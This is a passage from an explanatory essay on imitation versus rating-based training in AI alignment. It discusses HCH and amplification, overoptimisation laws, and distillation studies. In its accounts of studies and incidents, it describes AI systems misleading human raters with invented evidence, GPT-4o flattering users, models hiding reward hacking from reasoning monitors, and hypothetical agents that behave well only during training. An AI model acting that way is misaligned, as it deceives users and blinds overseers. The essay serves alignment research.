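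An earlier paper co-written by Cohen and Hutter, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), proves a related theorem about an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and consults the demonstrator less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the theorem puts an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator. This covers disasters the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause, but not those the demonstrator might well cause.

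The 2025 essay answers six arguments that an advanced imitator could still cause human extinction:

| How the imitator might go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| The part that directs its attention seizes resources to improve its predictions | That part has only ever affected a calculation, so it has no reason to think it can affect the outside world |
| It suspects that unseen intelligent beings produce its data, and copies "mistakes" they plant there | A simpler theory explains the same data without the beings |
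| It learns to reach goals in the best possible way, because that is simpler than reaching them as a person would | Human effort is easy to distinguish from optimal planning, and the imitator has to fit all its data |
| It continues a story in which an AI takes over the world | Human authors can't write a plan that would really work |
| It needs a planner inside it to simulate human planning, and the planner takes control | The planner only produces a plan, and nothing carries it out |
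| An agent inside it imitates well during training so that it can act differently later | Training would wear away an agent that adds nothing to the imitation |

The last argument matters most for Hubinger's test, because such an agent could have the lowest possible loss on any finite set of training questions. Cohen and Hutter reason that one part of the network would need to work out what a person would do, while the agent would only have to approve the result during training. They argue that approving it takes essentially no computation, so training should put the agent's parameters to better use. They don't call this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

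On a forum page about Cohen and Hutter's essay, a commenter named Matthew accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. Matthew thought imitators are probably safe because imitation is unlikely to give them godlike powers. Matthew argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly could. Another commenter replied that wealth brings diminishing returns, so someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks to reach $10 trillion. Matthew would have been surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted $10 trillion without broad consent, provided they could get and spend it.

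Matthew's objection applies especially to HCH, because amplification is meant to go beyond what one person can do. The other half of Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger. Matthew was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't want to cause human extinction, though he noted that nobody has direct evidence about people with the power to do so.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are more concerned about whom the system imitates. Language models learn from text by almost every kind of writer, including malicious ones, and a prompt can make the model imitate any of them. Even ordinary people sometimes deceive others, seek power and protect themselves. An imitator could also become more capable than any of the people it imitates, since it learns from all of them, can use fast search programs and can work with millions of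 copies of itself. HCH avoids part of this problem because its designers choose whom to imitate, but they would still be giving human motives to something far more capable than a human.

One compromise is to train on ratings while using a KL penalty to keep the system close to an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't a reliable way to control a system when the imitator is a learned prediction of a trusted person's behaviour. Suppose the person would never give answer C. A perfect copy would assign C zero probability, so the penalty for choosing it with any positive probability would be infinite. A learned predictor that isn't certain might assign C a probability of one in a million. The penalty for always choosing C is then β × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, where β is the penalty's weight, and a high enough rating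 can outweigh it.

### What each tree could achieve

Imitation could be safe but too limited. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) agrees that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because they copy people who aren't. But he expects that imitation can't take a system far beyond human data, so developers will turn to systems that search for whatever actions achieve their goals. He thinks those systems will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

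In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes used partly invented numbers to illustrate how much of current language models' ability comes from imitation. A model might produce a correct, difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after learning to predict text, 1 percent after training on ratings, and 30 percent after training on problems with checkable answers. Imitation would account for 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increased. Byrnes said this might change as training on checkable problems grows.

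Byrnes also imagined sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, but he thought that language models as we know them wouldn't. A commenter replied that perfect imitators of people would invent them too, because people did, and that a failure would show only that the models were imitating badly. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to new subjects. His answer is a reason to doubt existing learners, but it doesn't limit what a perfect learner could do.

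HCH's members can combine many short pieces of work, so they don't need to learn for centuries. A commenter on Christiano's essay asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions of the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass around references to material too long to read. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that one day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

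HCH also specifies what a system should imitate once it surpasses a single person's abilities. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) points out that language models have no examples of superintelligent AI in their training data. A model that reinforcement learning takes beyond human level therefore has to extrapolate how a superintelligent version of its character would behave, and the result may not be what humanity would want on reflection. A perfect imitator of HCH would copy a definite answer, although nobody could build the full tree to find out what it is.

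Hubinger thought HCH might fall short on problems that need a flash of insight. People usually can't describe how they reach an insight, so they may not be able to divide the work into subquestions. HCH could still be competitive if its members can always break a hard task into easier ones. Only the people who supply the training data need this skill.

The approval tree can use ideas and arguments that no person would think of, provided a person can recognise their value. If people are much better at recognising good ideas than producing them, the approval tree should be more capable than HCH. Christiano similarly guessed that systems trained on ratings could probably match the ability of their underlying learning algorithm, while systems trained to predict people probably couldn't.

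The approval tree can also produce convincing but bad ideas. People will notice the problem if an idea fails as soon as someone tests it. But Hubinger warned that if it takes years to fail, ratings may look like the better method for a long time before anyone discovers otherwise.

HCH could run the letter-by-letter search to find ideas no person would have had, but it would also find the most persuasive bad ideas. These do little harm when people can check the result reliably, as they can with proposed factors of 8,633. People may have no such check for a question such as whether to build the bridge.

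## When the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does

A perfect copier of the amplified overseer would reproduce HCH. Real systems often can't copy that well, which was Christiano's objection to the copycat.

### A robot that learns to fail

*Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95 percent of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 percent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

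The person would want the robot to stack slowly. But the person never does that, so by several natural measures a robot that always fails is the closer copy:

| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 5% | 0% |
| KL from robot to person | 3.0 | infinite |
| KL from person to robot | infinite | infinite |
| How often a judge can name the performer from one trial | 97.5% | 100% |

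The KL from robot to person, like the one in the KL penalty, averages over what the learner does. For the failing robot this is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be infinite if the robot stacked slowly even once in a million trials, because the person never stacks slowly. The judge in the last row sees one trial, which is equally likely to be the robot's or the person's. The judge can always identify the robot from a slow stack but not from a collapse, because the person's stack occasionally collapses too.

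Ordinary imitation training instead averages over what the person does, and the KL in that direction is infinite for both robots because neither ever stacks fast. To get finite values, suppose the robot stacks fast once in 1,000 trials. If it fails in all the others, the KL from person to robot is 6.36. If it splits the others equally between failing and stacking slowly, the KL is 6.40. The penalty for slow stacks is therefore small in this direction, but failing still gives the lower KL. Now suppose the person stacked fast in 94 percent of trials, stacked slowly in 1 percent and failed in the other 5 percent. For a robot that can't stack fast, the closest copy in either direction would still fail five times for every slow stack.

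The direction matters more when the learner can produce only one kind of behaviour at a time. For example, a driver might pass a rock on the left half the time and on the right the other half, while the learner's steering angles always cluster around a single value. Averaging over the driver's choices penalises the learner for missing either side, so the best cluster is a wide one centred on the rock. If the average is over the learner's choices instead, the learner is penalised for steering where the driver never does, so the best cluster lies to one side of the rock.

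Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran a numerical version of this problem. Their demonstrator's choices among ten numbers had several peaks, but the learner could produce only a single bell curve. Ordinary copying spread the curve over all ten numbers, while training the learner on its own samples concentrated the curve on peaks it could reach. The second method wouldn't help the robot, because it can reproduce only the person's failures.

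Training on ratings avoids this problem. If the overseer rates a fast stack 1, a slow stack 0.9 and a collapse 0, a robot that cannot stack fast will learn to stack slowly when trained to maximise its rating. This is why Christiano fell back on maximisation, despite its risks.

### An overseer who outgrows the learner

In iterated amplification, the amplified overseer is supposed to remain more capable than the system M. M's network has a fixed size, so after enough rounds of training the overseer may give answers that no network of that size could reproduce.

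Suppose the overseer, with M's help, works out that a long list of numbers adds up to 4,613, but M on its own can only estimate such sums to within 50. If M learns by copying, it spreads its probability over exact-looking numbers near 4,600, and its answer is wrong about 99 times in 100. "About 4,600" would be a better answer, but the overseer never writes "about", so M has no such answer to copy. An overseer who rated answers instead could give "about 4,600" a rating of 0.8.

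According to Wei Dai, Christiano considered the learner's inability to do what the demonstrator does a big problem for imitative amplification. Dai listed it among the reasons Christiano and the research organisation Ought had moved to approval-based amplification. On this view, a system that approximates HCH as closely as it can won't give good answers unless "closely" is defined in a rather sophisticated way. Ratings can provide that definition, because the overseer decides which departures from HCH matter.

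Dai replied that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and find the right level by trial and error. It would make its answers harder until the system stopped learning well, then return to easier ones and try another way of improving them. No one answered this suggestion.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano had already described a similar procedure in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. It has three players: Hugh, the human overseer; Arthur, the system in training; and Eva, a second learned system. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses which attempt was Hugh's. Arthur tries to imitate Hugh, and Hugh tries to imitate Arthur as far as he can while still doing the task.

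In the blocks example, Eva would soon learn that fast stacks come from Hugh. Hugh would then slow down to 10 seconds, a pace both he and Arthur can manage. Since Hugh would now always succeed, Eva would recognize Arthur if he failed, so he would have to stack the blocks to fool her.

The procedure fails if Eva can divide all the ways of doing the task into two sets, "Hugh" and "Arthur", such that Hugh can't learn any of the "Arthur" ways and Arthur can't learn any of the "Hugh" ways. If Eva cannot learn such a division, Arthur can learn the task. Christiano calls what Arthur can learn the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, and it can be much weaker than either. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving.

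Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example from a video game. The human player, Hugh, sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. The evaluator, Eva, might adopt the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A machine trained to satisfy that rule would try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could otherwise score as well as Hugh. Hugh can fix this by not collecting stars, so that Eva has to learn a different rule. Other differences are harder to remove, such as the kind of path each player takes through the game, but Hugh could make his paths look less human by steering an AI-controlled character with instructions like "move to point X".

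The procedure makes several demands:

- Eva must be able to tell success at the task from failure. Otherwise Arthur could fool her without doing it.
- Hugh must understand what gives him away, whether from detailed feedback, from a transparent model or from explanations that Eva learns to write.
- Eva and Arthur need to be roughly equal in ability, which experience with similar two-network games suggests is important.
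- Eva has to train against Arthur's earlier strategies as well as his current one, or the two may go round in circles.

The game is also laborious, so Christiano would play it for only a few of Arthur's decisions, as in the coin-flip scheme, or when another system suspects an error. Everything pauses while Hugh prepares his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva then guesses whose action is whose. This procedure only brings Arthur up to the intersection. To go further, Hugh must use AI assistants, as in amplification, and Christiano was less sure that this would work here than with ratings.

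In return, nobody trains Arthur to bring about any result in the world. Only Hugh thinks about the task. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

A demonstrator can also help by giving reasons. In Arbital's *Imitation and justification*, a Go player explains each move, for instance by pointing out which groups of stones are dead. The machine learns to reproduce both the moves and the explanations, and discards the explanations when it plays. Christiano noted that the explanations might need adjusting before a machine could learn them.

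### Small models copying large ones

Language-model developers now do something similar when they train a small model, the *student*, on the written-out reasoning of a stronger one, the *teacher*. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, reflective reasoning with short reasoning, both from 32-billion-parameter teachers, and also compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the students in the Qwen2.5 family:

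| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from the simpler demonstrations, and the largest from the harder ones. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Training mostly changed how the students used stylistic words such as "wait" and "but", so they may have learned the style of long reasoning more readily than the reasoning itself.

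In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) found two problems with this experiment, which otherwise looks like good evidence for Christiano's objection. First, it did not compare the students' scores before and after training. When Kajitsuka's team added that comparison, most of the students had got worse, so the experiment had mainly measured which teacher did less damage. Second, it used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's advantages, its ability to supply correct answers to more problems.

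Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran their own test on 15 reasoning tasks where teachers did much better than students, keeping every correct answer from each teacher. Copying a larger or a smaller teacher reliably helped on 11 of the tasks. On 8 of those, they saw signs of a capacity gap, meaning that the smaller teacher did better with the smallest students and lost its lead as students grew. They saw such signs on only 2 of 10 tasks when comparing long and short reasoning. When one teacher was far better than the other, its students were better or about as good, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. Most of these results come from single runs with small test sets.

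So copying a stronger model can leave a student worse off than no training at all, as the objection predicts, but a wider gap in ability doesn't reliably make things worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, advises developers to choose a teacher that suits the student instead of the strongest one. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Past some point, strengthening the teacher made the student worse.

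### Teachers that score the student's own answers

In the experiments so far, the student trained on text that the teacher had written. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. The score for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability),

and training raises the average score. This minimises the KL from student to teacher, the direction that averages over the learner's behaviour. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates it with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small student treated the question as plain arithmetic. A larger teacher gave low scores to the words that started the student down the wrong path, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

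The student therefore gets detailed corrections of its own mistakes, many of which a teacher's demonstrations would never contain. In results from the Qwen3 team that Thinking Machines quotes, this method reached 74.4 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 percent and took ten times as many GPU hours.

The stacking robot would still learn to fail under this objective, and something similar has happened to language models. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a student model that learned to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stop. The teacher would very probably have begun the same way, so the student scored well without answering anything. This happened partly because the scores were averaged over the length of the answer, which lets a student gain by leaving out the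 riskier parts. Limiting extreme token scores fixed the problem.

Wang and colleagues also used four different teachers to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, was the least effective, and its student stayed near 2 percent on a hard mathematics test. On average, this teacher gave higher scores to the student's wrong answers than to the right ones. The most effective teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same extra training.

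*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a good result with the same student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained by reinforcement learning. But that teacher had started from the same kind of base model as the student, so the two already gave high probability to the same tokens more often. In another experiment, a student that had improved through reinforcement learning was trained to copy its earlier version, which erased the improvement. Copying a larger model from the same family erased it just as thoroughly, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student.

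Similar habits in teacher and student therefore seem to matter more than the gap in ability. The two teams disagree about why a strong teacher fails. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that even failing teachers gave higher scores to correct answers overall, and suspect that the scores give the student too little guidance about which small changes to make. They got some failing pairs to work by first training the student on the teacher's answers.

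### Teachers that can see the solution

The closest parallel to an amplified overseer is on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student with a worked solution in its prompt. Like an overseer who has just read the answers to several subquestions, the teacher does better than the student because it has information the student doesn't.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured this advantage by cutting off the student's attempts partway and letting either copy finish them. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the teacher reached the right answer 77 percent of the time and the student 37 percent. When it had ended in a right answer, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. The teacher's advantage was therefore concentrated in the failed attempts, where the student had no access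 to the teacher's extra information.

Hossain's team also proved that when training minimises the KL divergence from teacher to student, the best possible student in such places averages the teacher's behaviour over all the solutions the teacher might see. Suppose half of the possible solutions continue by factoring and half by substitution, and the teacher always follows the one it has. The best student chooses each method half the time, and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, remains however long training continues.

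Self-distillation raised mathematics scores by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 points for one with 4 billion, and only 0.14 points for one with 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues gained 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes. They trained only on attempts that had reached the right answer, where the student can follow the teacher, and replaced the worked solution with another of the student's own attempts. This required generating more attempts.

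Other results suggest that showing the teacher the solution adds little. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that teachers shown only the problem often matched or beat teachers shown the solution. Whether the teacher reasoned at length mattered more. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), showing the solution to a stronger teacher made its student less accurate, and the student's reasoning became shorter. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, reports relative losses of up to 17 percent for models that reason before answering, and explains that a teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating. A student that copies this confidence without having the answer loses the habit of checking its work.

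The same problem could arise in amplification if the overseer writes down only a conclusion drawn from subanswers that M never sees. M may then learn to sound sure of conclusions it can't reach. The parallel isn't exact, because M also trains on the subquestions and may eventually be able to work out the subanswers itself.

### Teachers that adapt to their students

Dai's suggestion, that the demonstrator should adjust to the learner, has since had several tests. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, gave a robot teacher Hugh's job. They trained it to maximise

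task reward − KL from teacher to student,

so it lost reward wherever the student couldn't predict its actions. In one test the teacher could see which cells of a maze were lava, but the student couldn't tell lava from safe path. An ordinary teacher took the short way through the maze, and students that copied it failed. The adapted teacher went the long way round, and its student followed. In a flying task, the adapted teacher learned to keep the drone's camera pointing forward, which it didn't need itself, so that the student could see obstacles.

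Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did the same for language models. Their teacher receives a problem with its solution and writes an explanation. Its reward rises with the probability a student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation, and falls if the explanation contains steps the student would have found improbable from the problem alone. Without that penalty, the teacher could just repeat the solution. Explanations from a 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the average score of a student of the same size on three tests from 39.2 to 49.5. Cleaned-up reasoning from far larger models, on the same number of problems, raised it to 46.6. The small teacher's explanations also worked slightly better for a 32-billion-parameter student (73.2 against 71.5), so their benefit was not limited to weak learners.

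Sometimes changing the wording of demonstrations is enough to change how well a student model learns from them. In *TraceForge* (2026), student models learned to program from one strong teacher's answers, accompanied by reasoning from one of two sources. They scored about 59 and 60 percent on two tests when the reasoning was in the style of their own model family, but 4 and 7 percent when the same answers came with generic-sounding reasoning. Scores that low suggest that the second set of students had trouble producing usable programs at all, so the gap may be unusually large.

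Two other projects train or prompt the teacher to work out what its student needs. *Sherpa* (2026) rewards a teacher for how much different types of student improve after talking with it, without telling it which type it is talking to. In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), teachers that first built a profile of the student taught better than teachers without one, and tests with misleading profiles helped confirm that the information about the student mattered.

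These results support Dai, but mostly on tasks where the student can reach the right result once the teacher finds a suitable route or explanation. The overseer with the long list of numbers has a harder problem, because no explanation will get M to 4,613 in one step. The overseer has to decide whether M should answer "about 4,600", "between 4,000 and 5,000" or "I don't know". To choose which to demonstrate, it has to rate how good each answer would be.

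## Answers that earn high ratings without being good

Ratings can guide a learner that cannot copy its overseer. For example, if the learner cannot work out that the answer is 4,613, the overseer can still reward "about 4,600". But training on ratings favours every answer the overseer rates highly, including those rated highly by mistake. Engineers call it *overoptimisation* when training keeps raising predicted ratings after true quality has stopped rising.

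### Searching until the judge slips

Wei Dai warned under Saunders's post that long training would find an answer the amplified overseer overrates. The warning started from *adversarial examples*, inputs on which a learned system fails badly although nothing looks wrong. For example, a program might label a photo of a cat as a toaster after someone changes a few pixels. An amplified overseer consists partly of learned systems, so it presumably fails on some inputs in the same way. If the answer system produces a misleading answer once in a million attempts, training that samples ten million answers will include about ten of them, even if the system doesn't understand the overseer or intend to deceive it.

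Saunders had hoped that the overseer could check answers more thoroughly as their number grew, and a calculation shows how that could work. If an overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting each bad answer, it has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one after judging 1,000 of them. If it instead takes more care each time, so that its chance of accepting bad answer number i is 1/(100 × i²), the chance that it accepts any stays below 1.7 percent, however many it judges.

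As Saunders stated, this hope assumes that for every misleading answer, there is some finite amount of computing power beyond which every overseer rejects it. The assumption seems reasonable for a long sum with a hidden error, but less so for an answer based on a false belief that the overseer and all its assistants share.

Saunders also hoped that the overseer could keep out bad answers by rejecting many that are probably good. This would require more sampling and might exclude unusual answers that are hard to check. Saunders presented both hopes as still needing justification.

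### Whether copying avoids the search

Christiano thought the problem would remain even if someone persuaded by Dai gave up ratings and had the system copy its overseer. Trying many actions and taking the one a judge scores highest is a good way to make decisions, and he expected that a system would have to do this in everyday use to remain competitive. Amplification also multiplies any searching its human members do. The judge therefore has to withstand a search whether the system learned from ratings or from demonstrations.

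Dai answered that an overseer's search is likely to be safer than the one in reinforcement learning. The overseer knows the question, so they can choose how many candidates to test and avoid kinds that might trigger a flaw in the judge. The training algorithm searches blindly, and its designer must set any safety limits for every situation in advance. An overseer could test thousands of possible factors of 8,633, because each is easy to check, but only a handful of arguments for building a bridge. This is a good reason to prefer copying while judges are unreliable, provided overseers know where their own judgment is weak.

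Christiano mostly hoped to make the judge trustworthy through *security amplification*, in which many copies working together are harder to mislead than any one of them, for example because each sees only a small piece of an answer. Dai had already assumed some such scheme and worried about the flaws it would introduce, because dividing a task into subtasks is like programming, and programmers make mistakes. Christiano had himself written that security amplification removes only the weaknesses from the human, not those from the learning process.

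### Answering from knowledge or from what people believe

A system can also earn undeserved ratings without finding any strange answer. Suppose it has been trained on years of sensor readings from a bridge and can tell that a cable is corroding, while a human inspector who sees only photographs would call the cable sound. When asked about the cable, the system could report the corrosion or give the answer it predicts the inspector would give. Christiano worried that training would produce a system that predicts the inspector's answer, because the two kinds of system are hard to tell apart.

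Suppose an inspector is right about 98 cables out of 100. An honest system and a system that predicts the inspector's answers will both agree with the inspector on those 98. On the other two, the honest system contradicts the inspector, so the predictor gets a lower loss when trained on the inspector's demonstrations and a higher reward when trained on the inspector's ratings. More data of the same kind makes training favor the predictor more strongly.

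A system trained to copy people is supposed to predict what they would say, so it does roughly what its designers asked for, but its knowledge of the corrosion goes unused. A system that maximises ratings can use that knowledge. If it also chooses which photographs to take, it has an incentive to choose angles that hide the rust. Amplification is meant to help by letting the inspector ask copies of the system about the sensor readings, but this works only if those copies answer honestly, and they went through the same training.

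Christiano suggested asking people whether one answer is much more wrong than another, and training the system to avoid definitely wrong answers rather than to match human answers exactly. This training would not penalize an honest system for phrasing an answer differently from a human. For questions about which answer is more useful, two systems could debate, with the honest one settling simple factual points along the way.

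A commenter objected that this mostly moves the problem, because deciding which of two answers is better requires a full model of human values, so the developers would now have to tell an honest judge from one that predicts human judgments. Christiano didn't claim to have a complete solution, and thought other difficulties were very likely to make the whole family of approaches fail.

### A law for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning

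Dai's argument implies that overoptimisation will happen eventually, but it does not establish how soon. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a rating model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller rating models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against the small models while tracking the large model's score, which they treated as the measure of true quality.

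They expressed quality as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the one it started from. Two constants, α and β, depend on the rating model and differ between the two methods. The table adds what follows from each formula by ordinary calculus:

| Method | Gain in true quality | Distance at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
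| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | 2 times the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | e^(α/β − 1) | 2.7 times the peak distance |

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, for example, quality peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per question. It falls back to the starting level at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Someone using best-of-n could therefore easily reach the peak but would rarely draw enough samples to fall back that far. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the system that the last step produced.

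Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger rating models gave higher peaks and slower declines, as did more data, although rating models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger answer system gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same KL distance from its starting point. Reinforcement learning moved a much greater KL distance than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL is a poor way to compare the two.

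The constants α and β seem to reflect two kinds of error. The first is random error. If a rating equals true quality plus independent random error, with equal spread in both, an answer rated 4 points above average should be expected to be only 2 points above average in quality. This error makes high ratings too optimistic, but a higher rating still predicts higher quality, at least when quality and error both follow a bell curve. Quality falls as ratings rise only if the rating model misjudges answers unlike those it learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been better in its training data, so it keeps rewarding length when answers are already far too long. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to this second kind of error.

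Their law doesn't account for a system that deliberately manipulates its judge, because the models of 2022 couldn't do this. They warned that the law might not hold for stronger models. They also treated the large model's score as the truth. When people are the judges, their mistakes add a second gap, between what they rate highly and what they want.

### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one should optimise given the number of comparisons. In a simplified model where true quality follows a bell curve, they proved that the gain can't exceed

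σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the system knows nothing about the quality of the rest. So it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M that suit the question, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln m) above average.

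The logarithm makes progress very slow. If every answer suited every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only 37 percent. The bound also implies that K, the amount of optimisation, should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks optimising for the rating model's errors.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human, and the rating models had 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest rating model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak quality, while M itself explained 57.1 percent. Plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so this test barely distinguishes it from the square root, but the square root fit better in tests with larger rating models. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the verdicts. However, the researchers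 found each peak using the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, and a developer who has only human comparisons can't see where the peak is.

### People who approved of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A 7-billion-parameter language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on predicted ratings. They then gave 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes per answer to judge whether the model was right.

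Training raised approval by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the rating model, but barely changed how often the answers were correct. With a rating model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. In a similar test on programming, the model learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the simple checks people tend to run.

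In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the original paper's training code. The code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which left too little information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The rating model was not given the passage. Neither the system nor the rating model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except persuasive writing. When Chandna's team repeated the original training, the system chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

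Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as predicted ratings rose. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing information was the only cause, because the newer model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people.

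In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers said many developers cut long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the rating model to imitate a person with no time to check it. Their paper had mentioned neither choice. The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but under conditions a competent developer would normally try to avoid. Those conditions do resemble the case amplification is meant for, in which the overseer can't check the answer alone.

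### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this signal is often useful, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. People evidently like agreement when they rate an answer, even if it does them no good later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

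Tests before the release didn't catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial preferred it. The trial relied on the same kind of snap judgment as the new reward, so it was bound to share the reward's bias toward flattery. A better rating model wouldn't have helped, because even a perfect prediction of which button a user will press would favour flattery.

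### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Overseers can also judge how a system reached its answer. Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor can check it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward through a shortcut without doing the task. Penalising reasoning that shows such signs seems natural.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts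 also rose by 26 percent, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the other run, though this is one small run with one comparison. An overseer can still learn from the reasoning without rating it.

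### Fresh ratings

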